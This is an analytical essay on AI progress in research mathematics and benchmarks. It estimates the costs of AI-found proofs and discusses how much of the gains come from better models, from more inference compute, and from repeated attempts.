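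Not all of the 372 results are complete solutions. OpenAI claims full solutions for 63 percent of them, or about 234, and special cases for another 27 percent. About 42 percent came with a complete Lean proof. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs, and 14 others had needed repairs, which is normal in research mathematics. The success rate was 9.3 percent if all 372 results count and 5.9 percent if only the full solutions do. OpenAI had earlier announced a rate of 45 percent, but such rates depend heavily on which problems are on the list, so the lower rate doesn't mean the model got worse.

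Still, publishing the number of problems posed was an improvement. In August, OpenAI had announced solutions to ten old problems by an internal version of Astra, and Willison (2026) noted that there was no information on how many other problems it had paid to attempt without solving. The cost of the successes was also unclear. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says the total number of tokens needed to find the solutions would cost roughly $2,000 at one of the company's public rates. That reads like $200 per problem, but Willison understood it as just under $2,000 for each.

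Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the work to resolve such questions. An independent group of mathematicians that advises on AI asked developers to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). OpenAI decided to continue, arguing that it needs to evaluate its internal models.

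### The Riemann hypothesis, HAWK and Aaronson–Ambainis

The most famous result is also the one whose inputs are least documented. On 20 November Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced that he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis "working with Claude", the company's family of models (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*). He released about 17 million lines of Lean, and by the next day independent mathematicians had confirmed that the proof was correct. Grey Enlightenment's blog post *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) notes that Alpöge has not disclosed how much of Anthropic's computing power he used.

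The length of the proof is a poor guide to how much compute it took. Alpöge first said that a written version would exceed 250,000 pages. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that he later called that figure a joke and that the real length is about 60,000 pages. Alpöge also said he had deliberately made the proof long and that most of it was probably unnecessary.

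Alpöge's own contribution is equally unclear. He may have supplied important ideas, or mainly kept the model working. In September, Epoch AI, a research group that maintains a list of open problems for testing AI, introduced a "human + AI" label for solutions in which AI was instrumental but not autonomous. It had previously credited such solutions to the humans alone. The new label is more accurate, but it doesn't show how much the humans and the AI each contributed.

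The choice of problem is less of a concern with the Riemann hypothesis than with the other results. The earlier results may cover only the famous problems that happened to suit AI. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, argues that this problem is different because people had named it in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI.

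Even so, it is hard to decide which earlier runs to include in the cost of the November proof. In August, an unreleased version of Claude proved that at least 67.2 percent of the zeta function's zeros satisfy the Riemann hypothesis, up from 41.6 percent. Anthropic described this as unexpected progress on a related problem, made while the model was attempting a different one, and did not expect the techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis. One could count that run as a failure, as the cost of the August result or, if it taught Anthropic anything useful, as part of the cost of the November proof.

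The HAWK attack, which effectively halves the scheme's key strength, has the clearest price, at $100,000. Willison quotes one of the prompts, which included the line "we are not looking for low hanging fruit". Human input therefore included setting a high standard as well as choosing a target.

The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture implies that on most random inputs, a quantum computer answering a yes-or-no question cannot use exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer. The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) reports that a research system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence found a proof on the third day of a run. The Navier–Stokes run took a similar amount of time, but a single agent working for 88 hours would have used about one ten-thousandth of that run's compute. The startup's scaffold also matters,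 because the model inside it came from another company.

### Binder's estimates

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) tries to measure both the results and what went into them across many problems. With help from an AI model, Binder searched zbMATH Open, the main index of the mathematical literature, and ranked open problems by how often the titles and abstracts of papers mention them. AI systems, or people with heavy AI assistance, resolved 32 of the top 100 in six months. That was more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a full year was four.

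| Rank by mentions | Resolved 1975–2025 | Share resolved per year | Resolved since May 2026 | Share resolved, annual rate | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 1.0% | 5 | 95% | 96-fold |
| 11–30 | 10 | 1.0% | 4 | 38% | 39-fold |
| 31–100 | 39 | 1.1% | 23 | 62% | 57-fold |
| 101–300 | 123 | 1.3% | 63 | 60% | 47-fold |

The overall increase is far too large to be an artifact of the ranking, but the differences between the rows may mean little. If four of the top ten problems had been solved instead of five, the first speed-up would have been about 77-fold. Binder suggests that luck or extra effort on famous problems may explain why so many of the top ten were solved. Also, the ranking measures how much mathematicians write about a problem rather than its difficulty.

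Binder finds little sign that AI mostly solved problems that a single clever counterexample could settle. Among the top 300 problems, about one AI result in five is an explicit counterexample, compared with one in four for the problems that people resolved over the previous decade.

In growth accounting terms, these speed-ups describe the growth of Y. Measuring A also requires data on the inputs, and Binder estimates one of them, the inference compute used for each solution. Across the nine problems with usable data, a solution took an average of 2.7 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, which cost about $110. The range was 1.6 × 10¹⁸ to 8.0 × 10¹⁹ operations, or roughly $7 to $330 at the same price per operation. Writing a proof in Lean cost far more, an average of $940 over 49 problems, so checking a solution may often cost more than finding it.

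Binder estimates that the Navier–Stokes solution took 6.5 × 10²³ operations and cost $2.7 million, about 24,000 times the $110 average for the other nine proofs. He treats it as an outlier. Including it would raise the average to about $270,000, so an average cost per AI proof means very little without a list of the proofs it covers.

These estimates are highly uncertain, as Binder says, because the laboratories do not release the figures he needs and only inconsistently publish the data he can use as a proxy. The nine problems are also just those with data, so they may not be typical.

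OpenAI published its token count for Navier–Stokes, which allows a rough check of Binder's figure. Simon Willison calculated from public GPT-6 Astra prices that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million. At that rate, the 130 billion tokens used on this problem would cost $6.5 million, or 2.4 times Binder's figure. Both amounts are consistent with the "millions of dollars" that OpenAI's executives mentioned. Some of the gap may be due to the difference between list prices and the cost of running the chips. The error could easily be larger for results with less documentation.

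To compare the $110 with human effort, Binder assumes that a successful solution takes a person at least one paper's worth of work, which he estimates at 0.37 years of full-time research. Assuming a researcher costs $100,000 a year, that is $37,000, and the cost ratio (the AI's inference cost divided by the human cost) is about 0.003. At the same salary, the Navier–Stokes compute would have paid for 27 years of research, compared with the seven years Andrew Wiles spent on Fermat's last theorem.

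### Marginal and full cost

All of Binder's figures are marginal costs. They measure the extra inference needed to solve one more problem, given a trained model and a problem it can solve. He chose this measure because, he argues, companies train their models mainly for coding and other valuable work, so mathematical skill is largely a side effect. A full cost would also include a share of everything else that made the success possible.

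Failed problems are the easiest of these to add. The table assumes OpenAI spent as much on each of the roughly 4,000 problems it posed as on an average success. It starts from Leech and colleagues' estimate of $100 to $1,000 and divides the total spending by different counts of successes.

| What the cost covers | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts only | $100 | $1,000 |
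| All attempts, divided by 372 results | $1,080 | $10,800 |
| All attempts, divided by about 234 full solutions | $1,700 | $17,100 |
| All attempts, divided by about 156 results with complete Lean proofs | $2,600 | $25,600 |

Including the cost of failures thus raises the cost per result about elevenfold, or seventeenfold if only full solutions count. This assumes that a failure costs as much as a success, which could be wrong in either direction. A model that runs until it reaches a limit spends more on its failures, and if each failure cost three times as much as a success, the cost per result would be about 30 times the original figure. If the model stopped early and spent only a third as much on each failure as on a success, the multiplier would be about four.

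Assuming equal spending, the whole October effort cost between $0.4 million and $4 million, about the same range as the estimates for Navier–Stokes alone. Binder's $110 would become about $1,200 if the October success rate applied to his nine problems. The comparison with human researchers would then also have to count failed attempts, because mathematicians spend years on problems they never solve.

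For HAWK, the adjustment depends on how many targets one counts. If Anthropic had spent $100,000 on each of five comparable schemes and broken only one, the cost per success would be $500,000. For Navier–Stokes, OpenAI used 2.3 times as many tokens on all the problems it attempted as on the proof itself. Counting them all toward Navier–Stokes would raise Binder's figure from $2.7 million to $6.2 million, but that would overstate the cost of the proof, because some of those tokens went to the Euler solution.

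When a model eventually solves a problem, its earlier failed runs are harder to see. A cost based only on the final attempt omits them, and the total cost depends on how many there were. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Mowshowitz makes the broader point that the $2,000 price of the August results leaves out some costs.

When compute costs this little, staff time can cost more. If an expert's time costs $100 an hour, Binder's average solution cost about as much as one hour of it. If experts spent ten hours choosing, checking and writing up each October result, that would add $1,000 per result, at least as much as the compute. The $2,000 for the August results covers only the tokens needed to find the solutions, not the time people spent preparing the manuscripts with the model's help.

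Training costs are much larger, but there is no objective way to divide them between mathematics and the model's other uses, such as writing software and answering customers' questions. Suppose a laboratory spends $1 billion training a model. Assigning 0.1 percent of that to its 372 results adds about $2,700 to the cost of each, and assigning 1 percent adds about $27,000. A better test is whether the laboratory would have spent less on training if it had not wanted the mathematics. If it would have spent the same amount, training adds nothing to the cost of these results, even though none of them could exist without it.

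The existing literature raises a similar problem. A published theorem can be reused at a marginal cost close to zero. But Anthropic says its August result on the zeta function drew on decades of research by mathematicians. A model without access to that research would presumably have achieved less.

Which cost to use depends on the decision. A company deciding whether to try an existing model on one more problem can ignore the costs of training and the literature, which are already paid, but not the chance of failure. The same is true of the mathematics department with a few thousand dollars. If it could use the October model at $100 to $1,000 per attempt, $5,000 would buy 5 to 50 attempts. If its problems were also like those on OpenAI's list, it could expect about 0.5 to 5 results at a success rate of 9.3 percent.

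## How much of the gain comes from more inference compute per task?

The most direct way to separate a model from its compute is to run an old model and a new one on the same problems at several budgets and plot score against tokens or dollars. If the new model's curve lies above the old one's at the same budget, that vertical gap is the model's contribution. If the new model also runs on a bigger budget, the rise along its own curve is the contribution of compute. Writing s(x) for the score at budget x, and supposing the budget grows from x₀ to x₁,

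total gain = [s_new(x₀) − s_old(x₀)] + [s_new(x₁) − s_new(x₀)]

The first bracket is the model's contribution and the second is compute's. As with Solow's capital, the split depends on the order of the steps. One could instead increase compute on the old model's curve first, then measure the gap between models at the larger budget. The two orders give the same split only if that gap is the same at both budgets.

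The curves can also be compared horizontally, by fixing a score and comparing the cost of reaching it with each model. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI agents, points out that this would fully describe progress if each new model just did the same work for a constant fraction of the old cost. It doubts that this is usually the case, because new models seem to reach some scores that earlier ones could hardly have reached at any price.

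Published estimates imply that inference compute accounts for between 15 and 92 percent of the gain on one practice mathematics exam, mainly because the researchers held different things fixed.

### The first reasoning models

The 92 percent comes from the philosopher Toby Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025), which studied the step from ordinary language models to reasoning models. Reasoning models write out a long chain of reasoning before they reply, and companies train them with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. To see how much of the improvement remained at a fixed answer length, Ord compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 with the October 2024 version of Sonnet 3.5, which he assumed was the model Anthropic had started from.

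Epoch AI had tested Sonnet 3.7 at several reasoning budgets. Ord plotted the model's scores against the logarithm of output tokens and found that they lay close to a straight line. He then measured how far the older model fell below that line at the number of tokens it used.

| Test | Gain at equal tokens (points) | Gain from more tokens (points) | Share from more tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (school competition problems) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
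| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science questions) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Mock AIME (practice papers for a US competition) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On MATH, Sonnet 3.7's longest chains of reasoning were about 30 times the length of the older model's answers. A gain of 28 points from a 30-fold increase is about 19 points for each tenfold increase. At that rate, the 6 points from training alone match the gain from roughly doubling the number of tokens.

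A straight line can't continue forever because scores stop at 100 percent. Ord reports that with S-shaped curves, training still accounted for much the smaller part of the gain. His assumption about the older model is also fairly safe, because if Sonnet 3.7 contained other improvements, they would have widened the gap he credits to reasoning training, and the true effect of that training would be even smaller.

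Two months earlier, Anson Ho and Arden Berg had used the same two models and reached a roughly even split. Their method, described in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, measures progress as a compute-equivalent gain. They fitted a curve relating training compute to scores across a family of models, then used it to estimate how many times more training compute the ordinary model would have needed to match the reasoning model. For the Claude pair, the gain was around 10-fold, with estimates ranging from 1 to 100. They then repeated the calculation for Sonnet 3.7 with extended thinking switched off. About half of the gain remained on a logarithmic scale, so they credited half to training and half to thinking for longer.

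The two splits differ mostly because Sonnet 3.7 wrote two to three times as many tokens as Sonnet 3.5 even with extended thinking switched off. Ho and Berg count the benefit of those extra tokens as training, though they mention this as a source of uncertainty, whereas Ord counts it as inference compute. At 19 points per tenfold increase, doubling or tripling the length of an answer adds 6 to 9 points on MATH. Moving those points from inference to training would raise training's share on MATH from 18 percent to between 34 and 44 percent, most of the way to an even split.

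Ord's version is better for growth accounting, because tokens are the input and a fair comparison gives both models the same number. Ho and Berg's is closer to what a customer needs when deciding whether to pay for extended thinking. Neither shows what would have happened without the reasoning training. Ord's charts show the older model as a single point, and it might have gained very little from writing 30 times as much. Ord says the training taught the model to make productive use of long chains of reasoning, so a causal analysis would also credit training with some of the 28 points.

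### Later models at equal budgets

Ord thought it more important to compare successive generations of reasoning models, but outsiders lacked the data. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) have since produced some. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues tested three generations of Claude Opus and three of GPT-5, released between May 2025 and March 2026. They gave every model the same scaffold, prompts and token limits, which ranged from 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, at least ten times what most published tests allow.

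The value of the extra tokens depended heavily on the test. On FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, raising the limit from the usual 1 million tokens to 10 million added about 12 points on average. The gain was similar on Humanity's Last Exam, which covers expert knowledge in many subjects, when the limit rose from 64,000 tokens to 5 million. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, raising the limit from 16 million to 30 million tokens added 0.3 points. Scores on HealthBench, a medical test, also rose only 0.3 points, although the limit increased more than 600-fold. An elasticity measured on one set of problems is therefore a poor guide to the elasticity on another. The FrontierMath figure is also uncertain, since the researchers used only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models.

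McFadyen and colleagues also split the improvement between generations into three parts. Reach is the share of problems a model solves in at least two of its attempts, reliability is how often it solves the problems within its reach, and efficiency is how few tokens it needs for them. Newer models had greater reach on all six tests in this analysis and were more reliable on five. They needed significantly fewer tokens on only four, which did not include FrontierMath. The pattern was much the same on the problems every model could solve.

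The gain from a better model cannot always be expressed as a multiple of compute. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving at smaller budgets than most of their successors. Once an older model's score stops rising with budget, no increase in compute will bring it up to the newer model's score, so the compute-equivalent gain is undefined. One could still calculate a gain from the easier problems that both models solve, but it would leave out most of the improvement.

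It also means that the gap between two models depends on the compute budget used to measure it. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) reports time horizons at different token limits. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled human. On hacking exercises, the best models had an 80 percent time horizon of roughly 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Twenty times the tokens produced a horizon seven times as long, an elasticity of about 0.65. For models released over the previous year, the upward trend in horizons was about 60 percent steeper at the larger budget. Two researchers who both hold compute fixed, as the method requires, could therefore still disagree about how fast models are improving if they choose different budgets.

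McFadyen and colleagues found that all ten models tested on these exercises, including Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind the HAWK attack, were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens, so the results don't show where the gains end. In earlier work on hacking tasks, AISI cautioned that it could not say precisely how much of such gains came from the scaffold and how much from the model.

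### Progress at a fixed price

Another approach uses prices for the whole market. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, combined Epoch AI's test results with archived token prices from April 2024 to November 2025. Multiplying the tokens each model used by their price gave the cost of running each test. For their main sample they dropped any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and cost. They then compared two regressions:

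logit(score) = α + β × time

logit(score) = α + β′ × time + γ × log(cost)

The logit of a score s is ln(s / (1 − s)), which can keep rising at a steady rate as s approaches 100 percent. The coefficient β measures how fast scores rose overall, and β′ measures how fast they rose among models that cost the same to run. If newer models scored higher only because they cost more, β′ would be zero.

| Test | Observations | β, no cost control | β′, with cost control | Reduction |
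|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 53 | 1.30 | 0.68 | 48% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 13 | 1.10 | 0.89 | 19% |
| Mock AIME | 42 | 2.60 | 2.20 | 15% |

A model that scores 50 percent on GPQA would reach 79 percent after a year of progress at a rate of 1.30, but 66 percent at a rate of 0.68. About half of the progress on GPQA therefore coincided with higher spending.

On the mock AIME the reduction was only 15 percent, although Ord had attributed 92 percent of the gain on the same test to longer answers. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have improved results without directly raising inference costs. That is hard to reconcile with Ord's chart, where almost all of the gain came with extra tokens. A better explanation is that Ord measured a single step, while the regression also covers the later period when cheap models gained the ability to reason.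 In the same price data, a model that cost 10 cents to run on the exam scored about as well as a $1 model had three months earlier. Because high scores no longer required high spending, the regression counted the improvement as progress over time. Longer answers could therefore have produced most of the first jump, even though later models made those answers cheap.

Larger models cost more per token and usually know more, so part of that half on GPQA probably reflects bigger models instead of longer answers. Ord's comparison avoids this problem if, as he assumes, the two models are the same size. The regression also has an error in the other direction, because it holds dollars constant and counts the extra compute from cheaper hardware as progress. On the estimate that Gundlach and colleagues use, hardware gets cheaper by about 30 percent a year, so a fixed number of dollars buys 1.4 times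 as much compute a year later.

The result also depends on the sample. When the researchers used only the seven models that had set a record on GPQA, the time trend was 1.00 with or without the cost control, which would suggest that higher spending contributed nothing. But samples this small are weak evidence for that, since in the equivalent regression for the mock AIME, with five models, higher spending goes with lower scores.

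Gundlach and colleagues also estimated how fast the price of reaching a given score fell. For models in the main sample, it fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA and 11.7 on the mock AIME, which they summarise as 5 to 10 times a year. The 90 percent intervals are wide, at 2.4 to 11.5 and 5.3 to 25.9, and the software data are too sparse to rule out that prices didn't fall at all. Prices fell fastest for the best performance, dropping 31-fold a year in the top band of GPQA scores and 1.7-fold in the lowest.

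Some of this decline came from thinner profit margins. Anyone can run an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of the computing. The price of a given mock AIME score fell by a factor of 4.7 a year among open-weight models, compared with 11.7 for all models. Dividing the open-weight figures by the fall in hardware prices leaves a decline of about threefold a year, which the researchers attribute to algorithmic progress. Hall's problem of market power applies here too, because measuring compute in dollars can make shrinking profit margins look like technical progress.

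Over the same period, the cost of running the best available model rose by 3 to 18 times a year. This cost can rise even while the price of inference falls. If the price falls 10-fold but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much inference, a new record costs 10 times as much as the last one.

### Are AI agents becoming more expensive than people?

The rising cost of record results led Ord to ask whether AI agents were becoming too expensive to use for the work they had learned to do. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert and fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from that time. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 percent. These horizons have grown exponentially for years. METR wants to measure the best a model can do, so it lets agents run until their results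 stop improving and gives little weight to cost.

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord used a METR chart showing how several models' horizons grew with spending. He divided the spending by the horizon to get an hourly cost, which he could compare with about $120 an hour for a human software engineer. At their cheapest, Grok 4 and Sonnet 3.5 cost 40 cents an hour and OpenAI's o3 cost $40 an hour. Hourly costs rose steeply as models approached their limits. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour for 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour for two-hour tasks, while o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half.

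Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord saw this both at each model's cheapest point and at what he called its saturation point, where 10 percent more spending lengthens the horizon by only 1 percent. He concluded that there was "moderate evidence" of exponentially rising hourly costs, and that unsustainable spending explained part of METR's trend. He warned that METR had estimated some of OpenAI's prices from an earlier model, so those costs might be several times too high.

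Ryan Greenblatt's reply, *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (Redwood Research), separates two reasons why AI costs rise. AI may be doing longer tasks, which also cost more when a person does them, or its cost may have risen relative to a human's for the same task. Greenblatt reserves the term "inference scaling" for gains that come from a higher ratio of AI cost to human cost. Only those gains bring AI closer to being too expensive to use. He suspected that most progress in 2025 did not depend on a higher ratio, except for some of the advances behind gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. His curves used invented data, so the essay clarifies the question but does not measure how much of the gain came from inference scaling.

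A later analysis of METR's published data estimated the cost of each run from its token count. Near each model's 50 percent horizon, successful runs by recent models cost roughly 3 percent as much as a human, and the ratio had not risen from one leading model to the next. The analysis also calculated an affordable horizon, the longest task that a model has at least an even chance of completing within a spending cap. From 2024 onwards, this horizon doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, whether spending was capped at 1/32 of the human cost or not capped.

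The same analysis found that Ord's method overstated hourly costs by a factor of 9 to 64. The spending limit on METR's chart applies to every task, including tasks much longer than the model's horizon. If a model can do 90-minute tasks for $1 and some four-hour tasks for $10, raising the limit from $2 to $10 lets it pass those four-hour tasks, which lifts the fitted curve and lengthens the 50 percent horizon. Ord's method then divides $10 by the new horizon, although a 90-minute task still costs $1. In METR's data, GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29, but the limit had to exceed $10 before its horizon reached that range.

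This objection to Ord's dollar figures seems convincing, and an error that varies sevenfold between models makes the trend unreliable too. But the 3 percent figure is probably too low to reflect what a company would pay, because it counts only successes, and models tend to succeed on tasks that are cheap for them. METR describes a measure called cost of pass, which is the cost of an attempt divided by its chance of success. If failures cost as much as successes, a 50 percent success rate doubles the ratio to 6 percent, not including the cost of checking which attempts worked. Counting failed runs raised costs especially for OpenAI's early reasoning models, but did not produce an upward trend.

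AISI's data also support Greenblatt. For 211 software tasks and 78 hacking exercises, AISI compared the human time for each task with the fewest tokens any tested agent needed to solve it. Tokens rose in proportion to human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that takes a human ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. At a constant price per token, the ratio of AI cost to human cost would therefore stay level or fall as tasks get longer.

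Ord had replied to Greenblatt in a forum discussion of the essay, before much of this evidence appeared. He accepted that some growth in inference costs might be harmless but doubted that Greenblatt had correctly distinguished it from other growth. He noted that the curves of several OpenAI models crossed, so a newer model could be cheaper at some task lengths and more expensive at others. Even a model that beat its predecessor at every budget could have a higher hourly cost at its cheapest point. Greenblatt answered that the curves came from cutting long runs short, which does not show the best an agent could do with a small budget. An agent working to a large budget may leave an important step until late, so its results at every earlier cut-off understate what it could do. Ord agreed that this was a good point, and he has elsewhere described his evidence as a weak and noisy trend from limited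 data.

Compute per task can increase a lot even if the cost ratio stays constant. If a model's horizon doubles and the ratio stays at 3 percent, spending on a task at the horizon also doubles. Comparing horizons with spending across models would therefore give an elasticity of 1 and no residual, the same bias as in any regression across model releases. The new model makes the extra spending worthwhile. For a single model at Ord's saturation point, the elasticity is 0.1, so ten times the spending would lengthen an old model's horizon by only about a quarter.

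METR has since proposed a measure that uses the full curves for both agents and people. The expenditure horizon is the largest budget at which an agent does at least as well as people who spend the same amount. METR first applied it to a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR estimated that human contributors needed about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, for each 1 percent increase in speed. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each. People should achieve an improvement of about 4 percent for that money, so an agent would need to match that to have an expenditure horizon of $10,000. METR considers the human figure very uncertain, but the figure usefully includes the time spent on ideas that did not work, which was most of the contributors' time.

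### How long do high costs last?

Ord has also argued that inference is a continuing expense, because a company pays for training once but pays for inference every time someone uses the model. He thought more reinforcement learning was a poor substitute for more inference. In a chart that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model, 100 times as much inference raised the score on a mathematics competition from around 20 to 80 percent, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent. With about half the gain for the same increase in compute, reinforcement learning would need a 10,000-fold increase to match the effect of 100 times as much inference.

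Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives two reasons for doubt. First, the chart has few data points and no numbers on its compute axis, and better training methods have probably made reinforcement learning more effective since then. Second, and more importantly, the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls quickly. Ord's analysis of agents covered only models that were among the best at release, so it could not show how soon cheaper models matched them.

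In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27 percent on FrontierMath. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Its tokens were more expensive, so the total cost fell only about threefold, a rate of fivefold a year. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given score generally falls very roughly 5 to 10 times a year, in line with the estimates of Gundlach and colleagues.

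If research mathematics followed the same trend, the Navier–Stokes run, which Binder priced at $2.7 million, would fit a mathematics department's budget of $5,000 in about three to four years. It could easily take longer, because much of the fall in prices comes from small models trained to imitate larger ones. Epoch AI notes that such models do disproportionately well on benchmarks and tend to be more brittle on other tasks.

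## How much can more attempts achieve without a better model?

Compute can also pay for running the same model on a problem again and again. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All k attempts then fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a probability p = 0.001 of succeeding on each attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 independent attempts is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 percent. A model ten times as likely to succeed on each attempt, with p = 0.01, has about the same chance with 100 attempts. Someone who sees only the announced proof cannot tell which of the two models produced it.

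The total cost of a result may not show how capable the model was either. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and costs c, the first success takes 1/p attempts on average, at an expected cost of c/p. A weaker model with p = 0.001 at $1 per attempt therefore has the same expected cost per success, $1,000, as a stronger model with p = 0.01 at $10 per attempt. The number of attempts is more informative, but it gives only a rough estimate of p. If the first success came on the 100th attempt, a 90 percent confidence interval for p runs from about 0.0005 to 0.03.

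When p is small, the formula is very close to 1 − e^(−pk), which depends only on the product of p and k. Ten times as many attempts therefore help as much as a tenfold rise in p. If a better model provides that rise and uses the same compute per attempt, its compute-equivalent gain is 10. The elasticity of the success probability with respect to attempts is close to 1 while success is unlikely, but falls to 0.58 when pk = 1 and 0.16 when pk = 3.

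### Experiments with repeated attempts

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) tested how many more problems a weak model solves when it gets more attempts. It measured coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solves. The first three rows of the table give some of its results. The last row comes from Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), which ran GPT-5 on most of the FrontierMath problems, 32 times each. The elasticity is the change in log coverage divided by the change in log attempts, so it is an average over the whole range of attempts.

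| Model and test | Attempts | Coverage, one attempt | Coverage, all attempts | Average elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, CodeContests (competitive programming) | 10,000 | 0.02% | 7.1% | 0.64 |
| Pythia-160M, MATH | 10,000 | 0.27% | 57% | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2, SWE-bench Lite (software repairs) | 250 | 15.9% | 56% | 0.23 |
| GPT-5, FrontierMath | 32 | 29% | 46% | 0.13 |

On SWE-bench Lite, the DeepSeek model with 250 attempts per problem beat the best single-attempt score of the time, 43 percent. With only five attempts per problem, it solved 29.6 percent of the problems for $10.80, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7 percent for $51 with one attempt. The Pythia result on MATH deserves more caution, because a program that checks only final answers will accept a lucky guess, and 10,000 attempts allow many guesses.

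Brown and colleagues also found that the coverage curves of models from the same family had similar shapes when plotted against the logarithm of attempts, with a better model's curve shifted to the left. Within a family, then, using a better model had the same effect as multiplying the number of attempts by a roughly constant factor, as the simple formula implies.

### Why coverage grows more slowly than the formula

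The formula describes one problem, whereas a test contains many problems with different values of p. Suppose half the problems have p = 0.1 and the other half have p = 0.0001. With 100 attempts at each problem, a model will solve nearly all of the easy half and about 1 percent of the hard half, or about 50 percent overall. Using the average p of about 0.05 in the formula would incorrectly predict 99 percent.

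With a full range of difficulties, the problems still unsolved after k attempts are mostly those with p below about 1/k. If the density of problems near p = 0 is proportional to p^(α−1), the share below 1/k is proportional to k^(−α). *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives the result for large k:

1 − coverage ≈ constant × k^(−α)

This is a power law, which falls much more slowly than the exponential (1 − p)^k. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) confirmed both patterns with Pythia models on 128 MATH problems. The failure rate on each problem fell exponentially, but the average across problems followed a power law because a few problems had a tiny p. According to *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026), each halving of the unsolved share multiplies the required attempts by 2^(1/α), which is about ten if α is 0.3.

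Attempts on the same problem also tend to resemble each other, since they share a model, a prompt and often a first idea. *When More Sampling Hurts* proves that this correlation always lowers coverage, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. If attempts succeed 1 percent of the time on average and have a correlation of 0.1, then under the beta distribution that the paper uses, 100 attempts have a coverage of about 21 percent, compared with 63 percent if they were independent. OpenAI gave different versions of the Navier–Stokes question to different groups of agents, which probably made their attempts less alike.

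If a model's chance p of solving a problem in one attempt is zero, more attempts don't help. Every Pythia model scored zero on CodeContests even with 10,000 attempts per problem. On FrontierMath, doubling GPT-5's runs from one to two raised coverage by 5.4 percentage points, but doubling them from 16 to 32 raised it by only 1.5, and Epoch AI guessed that coverage would never pass 50 percent. Epoch AI then gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten problems that no model had solved, and every attempt failed.

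It is hard to distinguish a p of zero from a small one. After 132 failures in a row, a p of 2 percent is still plausible. Epoch AI gives the example of a ten-step problem where the model gets each step right half the time. Then p is about 0.001, and the model has an even chance of solving the problem within 709 attempts.

*What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that testing a model with n attempts per problem doesn't determine the share of problems it would solve with more attempts, however many problems the test contains. This limits any forecast of what a larger search would achieve. For example, a model that scores 10 percent with one attempt per problem might have a 10 percent chance on every problem, and 100 attempts would then solve nearly all of them. Or it may always solve a tenth of the problems and never solve the rest, so 100 attempts would add nothing.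 Extrapolating from a fitted curve such as the power law means assuming which case holds.

### When a better model reaches further

FrontierMath's hardest tier, Tier 4, has 48 problems, and earlier runs of all models had together solved 13. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that a single run of GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15, including four that no model had solved before. More runs of the older models might eventually have solved those four, but this is doubtful because GPT-5's gains from additional runs shrank on the easier tiers.

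More attempts can sometimes make up for a weaker model. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38 percent on Tier 4, and that the ordinary GPT-5.4 also solved 38 percent of the problems at least once in ten attempts. Both models are from the same generation, though, so the comparison tells us little about the effect of replacing an old model with a new one.

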